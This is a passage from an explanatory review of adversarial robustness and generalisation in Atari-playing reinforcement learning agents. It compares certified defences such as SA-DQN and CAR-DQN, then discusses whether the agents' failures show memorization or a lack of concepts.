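Li and colleagues' tests suggest that searching for the worst nearby image matters more than giving more weight to the worst examples in the batch. When they kept the search but weighted all examples equally, the agent scored 36,760 under attack in Road Runner. The full method scored 48,230, and DQN trained on its usual average error scored 0.

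### Scores on four games

The table gives Li and colleagues' results, averaged over 50 games. SA-DQN and CAR-DQN are the convex relaxation versions. Clean return is the score without an attack, and the robust returns are scores under ten steps of PGD at every decision. The certification rates are for a budget of 1/255, the same one the robust agents trained with.

| Game and agent | Clean return | Robust return, ε = 1/255 | Robust return, ε = 5/255 | Certification rate |
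|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pong:** DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | 0% |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.6 | 100% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.8% |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 97.9% |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 98.6% |
| **Freeway:** DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 100% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 99.8% |
| WocaR-DQN | 30.8 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 99.2% |
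| CAR-DQN | 33.2 | 33.2 | 27.6 | 98.1% |
| **Bank Heist:** DQN | 1,317 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,030 | 99.1% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,093 | 98.2% |
| WocaR-DQN | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,094 | 98.7% |
| CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,191 | 97.4% |
| **Road Runner:** DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 3,074 | 81.9% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 23,248 | 99.4% |
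| WocaR-DQN | 43,686 | 45,636 | 6,538 | 95.6% |
| CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 15,592 | 76.0% |

At a perturbation budget of 1/255, all four methods remove nearly all the damage, and CAR-DQN does so with little or no loss of clean return. This supports the claim that robustness at this budget need not reduce performance. The higher clean returns in Road Runner are weaker evidence that robust training improves play, because the robust agents started from the standard DQN and trained for another 4.5 million steps.

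The protection doesn't always extend beyond the training budget. SA-DQN is certified for every decision in Pong at 1/255, yet it loses nearly every point at 5/255. A high certification rate also doesn't predict the best score. In Road Runner, CAR-DQN has the lowest rate of the four robust agents but the highest return at 1/255. The rates also vary between experiments. In another set of runs, CAR-DQN's rate in Road Runner was 94.7 percent, and Zhang and colleagues reported 47.5 percent for SA-DQN in that game, rather than 81.9 percent.

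For decisions without a certificate, robust return depends on the attack used to test the agent. At 5/255 in Pong, RADIAL-DQN scored 21.0 under PGD but only 4.9 under MinBest, a method based on Huang and colleagues' attack. On a simulated walking robot, an SA-PPO agent scored 4,875 without an attack, 4,833 under an attack that tries to change its actions as much as possible, and 997 under the learned attacker PA-AD. The Atari agents in the table did not face a learned attacker.

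### Guarantees about the score

Certifying single actions leaves the total score uncertain. Other methods bound the expected return directly, usually for a "smoothed" policy, which adds random noise to its input before choosing an action. The noise makes the true input and a slightly perturbed one harder to distinguish, which limits how much an attacker can change the agent's behaviour.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended these bounds to agents that dislike risk. Instead of the average return *X*, they bound

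$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big], \qquad \beta < 0$$

which gives more weight to bad outcomes. If a policy returns 0 or 10 with equal chance, its average is 5, but with β at −1 this measure is only 0.69. A policy that always returns 4 scores 4.

Training agents to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed return, especially with large budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered it again, because the policies became overcautious.

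These guarantees assume the attacker has a single L2 budget for the whole game. The method doesn't cover the L∞ limit used in the Atari table, which applies to each input separately. Changing all 28,224 inputs by 1/255 gives an L2 change of 0.66 per decision and a total of about 21 over 1,000 decisions, so a guarantee would need a total L2 budget of about 21 to cover the same attack.

### Caution during play

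The defences in the table change the network's weights, and the agent then picks the action with the highest Q-value as usual. Pessimistic Q-learning, which Sun and Zheng introduced in 2024, also changes how the agent chooses. The agent keeps a set *M* of true states that fit everything it has seen and done so far, and picks the action whose worst value over that set is highest:

$$\pi(\tilde{s}) = \arg\max_a \min_{m \in M \cap B(\tilde{s})} Q(m, a)$$

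where *s̃* is the perturbed observation. If the agent could be in either of two places, and moving up is worth 10 in one and −10 in the other, it will prefer an action worth 3 in both.

The original method uses this worst-case reasoning in training too. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) separated the two uses. They trained one set of Q-values with pessimistic targets and another with ordinary targets, both on data collected under attack. They then tested each set with both the cautious rule and the usual one. Their experiments used small grid worlds and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, but no Atari games.

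The cautious rule used during play provided most of the protection. On a 5-by-5 grid, the researchers scored each agent by its worst result across 21 learned attackers and play without an attack. Switching to the cautious rule improved this score in 89.6 percent of 500 runs with the pessimistic Q-values and in 76.4 percent with the other Q-values. When agents already used the cautious rule, pessimistic targets improved the score in 65.4 percent of runs. In CartPole, the rule also protected an ordinary DQN that had never trained under attack. Under a random search for harmful perturbations, this DQN kept the maximum score of 500 with the cautious rule, compared with 300 with the usual rule.

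Agents trained on attacked observations, but with the ordinary targets and the usual rule, did about as well under attack as agents trained with standard Q-learning. Retraining on perturbed Atari frames similarly failed.

On the small grid, the cautious rule lowered the average score without an attacker from 7 to −687, because the agent could rarely rule out being next to a bomb and often wandered until the game ended. It also took 2 to 34 times as long per decision. In CartPole, the program checked 16 possible states, using two values for each of the four inputs. Doing the same for an Atari frame would mean checking 2<sup>28,224</sup> states, so an Atari version has to estimate which ones are plausible.

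Sun and Zheng did report Atari scores for their method, and the loss was much smaller. It scored 19.9 instead of 21 in Pong without an attack, and 28.8 instead of 34 in Freeway. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test SA-DQN, WocaR-RL or CAR-DQN, so their finding doesn't show that the protection from those methods also comes from the rule used in play.

### Visible changes

None of the guarantees covers the visible changes described earlier, because raising Breakout's paddle alters a few pixels by far more than 5/255. Training with a much larger ε would not solve this. If the ball is white on black and ε is 0.5, the attacker can turn two frames with the ball in different places into the same grey picture. SA-DQN's penalty would then push the agent to make the same move wherever the ball is.

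Robust training might still help indirectly, by making the network rely on sturdier features. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared SA-DQN agents with ordinary Double DQN agents and found that robust training changed which perturbations the agents were vulnerable to, as well as making them less vulnerable overall. Korkmaz used Carlini and Wagner's method to find the smallest perturbation that changed each agent's action, then measured how finely it varied across the screen. High-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next, while low-frequency ones brighten or darken broad areas. In Road Runner, Bank Heist and Freeway, the perturbations for the robust agents were concentrated at lower frequencies than those for the ordinary agents.

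This result is a reason for concern because recolouring a background is also a broad change. But it only shows which kind of perturbation is most effective against each agent, so it doesn't tell us which agent loses more points when the background changes.

In a second test, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to black and mapped how much value the agent's resulting choice lost for each pixel. One summary of these maps divides the sum of the losses by the square root of the sum of their squares. If *n* pixels matter equally and the rest don't matter, the result is √*n*, so squaring it gives a rough count of the pixels that matter.

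| Game | Ordinary agent: ratio (rough pixel count) | SA-DQN: ratio (rough pixel count) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 (2,890) | 20.5 (420) |
| Bank Heist | 38.4 (1,480) | 4.9 (24) |
| Road Runner | 33.1 (1,100) | 11.3 (130) |
| Pong | 49.8 (2,480) | 2.0 (4) |

The robust agents' sensitivity is concentrated on far fewer of the 7,056 pixels. Korkmaz concludes that robust training removes some weaknesses and creates others. However, an agent that can be misled through only four pixels may well be safer than one that can be misled through thousands. The ratios measure how widely the sensitivity spreads but not how strong it is, so we can't tell from them whether the concentration is good or bad.

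Korkmaz also reports perturbations below 1/255 that defeat SA-DQN's certified defence. This is hard to reconcile with the 100 percent certification rate in Freeway, because a valid certificate rules out any such perturbation. One possible explanation is that Korkmaz attacked agents trained with the PGD version, which had no certified actions in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

According to Li and colleagues' summary, Korkmaz's "Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness" (2023) found that even agents trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL remain vulnerable to some directions of change that don't depend on the particular policy. Li and colleagues' own Atari comparison uses only attacks with a pixel budget, so it can't show whether CAR-DQN is any less vulnerable to them.

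In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) ran a more direct test by changing the game itself. They used Overcooked, in which two cooks make and serve soup. Before play began, they made at most three small changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. These situations can occur in normal play, and the cooks can still do their job.

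The table shows the agents' scores averaged over six kitchens. All the agents use PPO. RADIAL trained against input changes of up to 1/255, while "varied starts" trained from a mixture of normal and changed kitchens. Wang and Liu's own method, BAT (boosted adversarial training), first teaches a trained agent to act in changed kitchens much as it does in the normal one, then continues reinforcement learning in both. Without the first step, an agent disabled by the changes would earn no reward to learn from.

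| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Changes chosen to cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL helped a little with changed kitchens but lowered the normal score by a third. Training from varied starts helped much more, with almost no loss in the normal score. Random starts similarly made the Amidar agent less brittle.

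The comparison favours the last two methods, whose agents were trained on the kinds of change used in the test. It is also an imperfect guide to Atari, because the Overcooked agents receive a coded map of the kitchen instead of an image. Training on codes shifted by 1/255 may not help an agent cope with an onion in an unexpected place.

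## What the failures say about memorized and conceptual competence

People who write about these failures often say that the agent only memorized the game, or that it doesn't understand what it is doing. Such remarks can mean at least four things:

- The agent stores routes, meaning sequences of moves that work from the usual start.
- It has fitted its responses to features of one game, such as a cannon of a certain width.
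- It relies on a shortcut, such as the position of the opponent's paddle in Pong.
- It lacks concepts such as "paddle" or "ball".

These claims predict different patterns of failure.

| If the agent… | New picture | New layout or rules | New situation | Missing cue | Tiny pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stores routes | No effect | Fails if the old moves stop working | Fails | No effect until play takes a new course | No effect |
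| fits features of one game | Fails if those features change | Fails if those features change | Fails if the screen looks unfamiliar | Little effect | May fail |
| relies on a shortcut | Fails if the cue looks different | Fails if the cue misleads | Fails if the cue misleads | Fails | Fails if they disguise the cue |
| lacks concepts | May fail | Fails if the old responses stop working | May fail | May fail | No clear prediction |

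The easiest explanation to rule out is that a DQN memorizes a fixed list of moves. An agent following such a list would ignore the screen, so its play could not be hurt by a red paddle or by pixels changed by a quarter of a brightness level. Both can ruin a DQN's play. The failures don't rule out the weaker claim that the agent plays well mainly in situations its own play leads to. Witty and colleagues call this repetition, and they point out that testing an agent in its training environment measures nothing more.

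The claim that agents learn features specific to one game has the broadest support. It explains why DQN's Breakout score collapsed when the paddle and ball turned red but not when the bricks did, and why widening the cannon cut the Space Invaders agent's score by 95 percent. The evidence that agents rely on a shortcut is strong in Pong but limited in most other games. It also varies by agent, since IMPALA kept most of its Pong score when the opponent froze.

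Missing concepts are the hardest to test for, because almost any failure seems to count as evidence. An agent with no concept of a paddle should fail when the paddle is moved up, but so should one that knows what a paddle does and can't find it. To tell the two apart, researchers have to identify the objects for the agent and see whether it still fails.

### The critics' case

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) bases much of its argument on Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must then reach it before time runs out. DQN trained on 200 million frames of the game, about 924 hours of play, and replayed each frame about eight times. It still scored less than 10 percent as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours.

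Later versions of DQN reached 83 and 96 percent, but slowly. The first of these was below 3.5 percent after two hours and at 46 percent after 231. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play online, and within 20 minutes of practice each played a game that beat the professional's average of 4,335 points. This compares single games with an average over 30 games, but the difference in learning speed is too large to be luck.

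A slow learner could still end up knowing what an igloo is for, so Lake and colleagues also argued that the trained network was inflexible. They wrote that changing the look of the objects, or the goal, would be "devastating" without retraining, but they reported no test of this. Blüml and colleagues later tested a related change. When they stopped Frostbite's ice floes, DQN lost almost all its score, while people did better. Results from other games are mixed for changes of colour.

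Lake and colleagues list other goals for playing Frostbite, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little, or finishing each level at the last moment. A person can adopt any of these goals when asked. A DQN has no input for such a request, and its Q-values estimate only future points. Always taking the action with the lowest Q-value would probably produce a bad score, but the Q-values can't be used to work out how to finish just ahead of a friend. The screen and rules stay the same, so the agent doesn't fail because of poor recognition. It fails because of how DQN is built, so the failure provides little evidence about what a particular network has learned.

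Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, objected to a popular video of DQN playing Breakout. According to its caption, the system "realizes" after 240 minutes of training that the best technique is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that the system doesn't know what a tunnel or a wall is, and has "just learned specific contingencies for particular scenarios". Psychologists who study animals call such captions overattributions.

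Marcus had little evidence when he wrote his essay in January 2018: Kansky and colleagues' Breakout variations, Huang and colleagues' pixel attacks, and similar results on a slalom game from his own company, for which the essay gives no numbers. None of these experiments tested DQN's tunneling. Kansky and colleagues' A3C agents had trained so briefly that they may not have played ordinary Breakout well, let alone dug tunnels. A direct test would be to open a gap at a random place in the wall and record whether the agent aims for it.

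Experiments done after the essay support Marcus's general point much better than the experiments in it do. The later work consists of the experiments with background shapes, game modes and unreachable states later in 2018, the study of 72 game versions in 2022, and the tests on simplified games in 2024 and 2025. It also shows more transfer than the essay's wording implies. For example, the Breakout agent kept 80 percent of its score when the player could steer the ball.

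### No reward for transfer

Training on one game doesn't reward an agent for handling another, so it seems odd to count its failure to do so against it. A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper made the related objection that people and DQN are solving different tasks, because people have years of experience with similar problems and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, but answered that machines meant to learn like people should face the tasks people face.

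The objection is a good reason to separate what a trained network has learned from what it could learn by the same method. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives an example from image recognition. Many networks label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, but networks trained on pictures whose textures no longer matched the objects began to go by shape. Such networks had been able to learn to use shape all along, but their usual training hadn't required it.

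More varied training also helps Atari agents handle changed games. Training with random starting moves nearly doubled the Amidar agent's reward in changed games, and IMPALA agents that trained on several versions of a game did better on new ones. Blüml and colleagues conclude that, without the right biases and evaluations, reward alone cannot produce agents that "truly understand". Their experiments don't support a conclusion that broad, because every agent they tested had earned its rewards on a single version of each game.

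The argument explains why an agent might never learn what a paddle is, but it gives no reason to think that the trained agents did learn this, so it fails as a defence of them. Varied training doesn't always help either. The CoinRun agents had it and still ran past the coin to the end of the level. The people in Blüml and colleagues' study also practised only one version, with no reward for preparing for another, yet most of them coped with the change.

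### What people bring to a game

People cope partly because they have practiced other things. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, more than a hundred times as long as DQN spent on Frostbite. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this experience matters by removing the cues that let people use it.

One study used a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and carry it to a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. It also used several redrawn versions of the game that looked different but worked the same way. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

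| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
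| No visual cues about objects at all | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. In the hardest version, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish it only by memorizing it. The researchers had to raise the pay because so many players gave up, so the average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

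Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent that gets an extra reward for reaching situations it can't yet predict. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. Most of the changes made no significant difference. The agent needed nearly twice as many steps only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its filters respond to the same pattern in the same way wherever it appears.

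These results weaken any argument that the agent learns in the wrong way simply because people learn the game in minutes. Much of the human advantage depends on objects such as ladders looking familiar. But Dubey and colleagues measured how long it takes to learn each version from the start, not how well a player who had learned the original could switch to another version. Their agent is comparable to the A3C agents trained from scratch on Breakout with a rectangle in the background, which scored about as well as on the standard game. Human experience doesn't explain why an agent that has finished training on one version can still collapse on the next, as DQN did when it failed to cross a road full of parked cars after training on 200 million frames of Freeway.

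Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 players a robot and a princess. The players went straight to the princess, following a cue that works in most games. Reaching her ended the game, so they missed the rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks critics often hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) calls this bias "anthropofabulation". In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner argues that critics also underestimate how much practice people get. A baby's ten minutes with a new toy may amount to tens of thousands of training examples, because each view of the toy counts as one and the brain replays these views during sleep.

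The recount changes little for practice on Atari itself. At 12 images per second, the upper end of Buckner's estimate for human vision, two hours of Frostbite come to 86,400 images, against DQN's 200 million, and DQN replays its images too. The warning about inflated standards applies to Lake and colleagues' remark on recoloured objects, since they tested neither people nor networks on them. It applies less to Blüml and colleagues, who measured human performance and reported the two games in which it fell. Buckner also sets aside the question of whether a network's strategies transfer to radically different tasks or stimuli.

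### Skills that a test can hide

Firestone mainly argues that a failed test doesn't always reveal missing knowledge. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a creature knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect things to fall. They drop their toys because they can't yet control their hands, though this can look like ignorance of gravity.

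Fairer tests can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, he seemed to lack the competence itself.

Gamrian and Goldberg's translator restored the Breakout agent's score without changing its policy, so the agent already had the skill. Fine-tuning can also reveal existing skill. In Freeway's heavy-traffic mode, an agent trained on the default mode improved far faster than one trained from scratch.

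The agents that received white boxes in place of objects are closer to the chimpanzee. They no longer had to find the objects, but they still lost most of their score in River Raid with restricted firing and in Frostbite with still ice. Hidden skill therefore can't be the whole explanation, though neither case is perfect evidence. The River Raid change calls for a different way of scoring, and the agents had little skill to lose in Frostbite.

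The distinction also affects comparisons on perturbed pixels. Firestone points out that some perturbations are too small to change anything on an ordinary display, so people who "aren't fooled" by them never had a chance to see them. In one experiment Firestone describes, researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for perturbations that still fooled them. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the attack had to add features that looked dog-like to people as well, and people who saw the picture briefly also tended to call it a dog.

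The distinction between lacking a skill and failing to use it can excuse any failure if applied carelessly. It requires independent evidence that the agent has the skill, such as a recovery in performance with the weights unchanged. Nobody has reported such evidence for the Space Invaders agent with the wide cannon, so it remains a guess that the agent still knew how to dodge.

### Predictive features that break easily

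Adversarial perturbations look like the clearest proof that a network has learned nothing sensible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they show something else. A feature, in their definition, is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation δ:

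$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[\,y f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Ordinary training reinforces useful features whether or not they are robust. A network will therefore learn features that are useful but fragile, and an attacker can exploit them.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training photograph until an ordinary classifier misclassified it. For example, the classifier might label a photograph "cat" even though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on the perturbed photographs, using the wrong labels, and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new network got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. In a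 harder version, they gave all photographs of the same class the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog, so the visible content consistently predicted the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7 percent right.

The new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds in real photographs, because quirks memorized from particular training pictures would not have helped it with new ones. If game-playing agents work the same way, their weakness to tiny perturbations is not evidence of memorization.

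That condition may well not hold, because a photograph is full of faint texture that might hint at its subject, while a Pong screen is a few flat shapes on a plain background. Ilyas and colleagues mention that a feature can fit their definition without carrying any fragile information if it combines a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. A DQN may contain such combinations, in which one part of a sum tracks the ball and the rest consists of leftover random weights on pixels that never change in play. The sum predicts the right move on every real frame, but an attacker can change it by altering those pixels. The experiment on photographs rules out this explanation for photographs, since a new network could not have learned anything useful from leftover weights. Researchers could run the same experiment on a game by perturbing each frame until a trained DQN preferred another action,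 training a new network to choose that action, and testing whether the new network could play.

Even for photographs, the account is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that networks that learn without labels can hardly use the fragile features, and describes these features as closer to shortcuts.

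The closest evidence from Atari is in Korkmaz's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021). A perturbation computed from an ordinary agent in Crazy Climber, a game about scaling a skyscraper, lowered a Pong agent's performance by 65.9 percent, even though the Pong agent had been trained to resist attacks. Korkmaz interprets this as evidence that agents learn the same fragile features in different games. However, there is no obvious reason why a pattern useful for climbing a building would also help in Pong, so the shared weakness may come from how such networks process any image rather than from useful information in either game.

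Buckner goes further and suggests that a network's answer on a perturbed picture may not be wrong, since it responds to real regularities that people can't see. That is arguable for photographs, where people decide what the label should be. In Pong, however, performance is measured by the score, and the agent loses points because it misses a ball that the perturbation hasn't moved.

### What having the concept would take

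To Lake and colleagues, a concept is a model of a kind of thing that a person can apply in new ways. Someone who has seen one example of an unfamiliar letter can recognise other examples, write the letter, split it into strokes and invent similar letters. Someone with the concept of a paddle should be able to find the paddle when its colour or width changes, predict where the ball will go and miss on purpose if asked.

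These abilities come in degrees, and a player can have one without another. A perturbation that looked like a second ball made DQN miss the real one, so something in DQN responds to balls, but it stops working when the ball turns red. It seems more informative to call this a ball detector that works on a narrow range of inputs than to argue over whether it is a concept. Human concepts have limits too. When Dubey and colleagues made their ladders climbable only by alternately pressing left and right, people took 3.6 minutes instead of 1.8, though they still worked it out within one short session.

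It is unclear whether agents that receive lists of objects have the concept. The Schema Network coped with a raised paddle, but the researchers had told it which parts of the screen were paddle, so it learned what paddles do without having to learn how to recognise one. The white boxes likewise come from software that people wrote for each game. Buckner makes the same complaint about the programs that rival neural networks at learning letters, because their designers put in much of the knowledge by hand.

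Giving an agent a list of objects doesn't guarantee that it will use them sensibly either. The SCoBot in Pong received the ball's exact position but still steered by the opponent's paddle. A3C with object information did no better than plain A3C when a wall blocked the middle of the screen. Such inputs provide the recognition half of the concept, but the agent still has to learn how to use the objects. It seems to learn this best when, like the Schema Network, it learns rules about what happens next instead of a response to each screen.

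### Models that already know what a paddle is

General-purpose vision-language models have a great deal of prior knowledge, but their available Atari scores are old and modest. *Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, 2024) had four models choose the moves in seven games. The best, GPT-4o, averaged 23.2 percent of the human score, and all four did worse than random play in Pong. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on seven games in which rewards are rare. In Freeway, it identified that the chicken has to go up and scored 21 with no training, though holding the joystick up earns about 23. In Montezuma's Revenge, it identified that it needed the key but couldn't time its jumps, and it scored 0. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4o in general, though PPO agents still ranked first on most Atari games in the contest mentioned at the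 start. Both GPT-4o studies used only the original games, so they don't show how much such a model's score would fall if someone raised the paddle. GPT-4o steers too poorly to have many points to lose, so a fair test would need a model that plays the original well.
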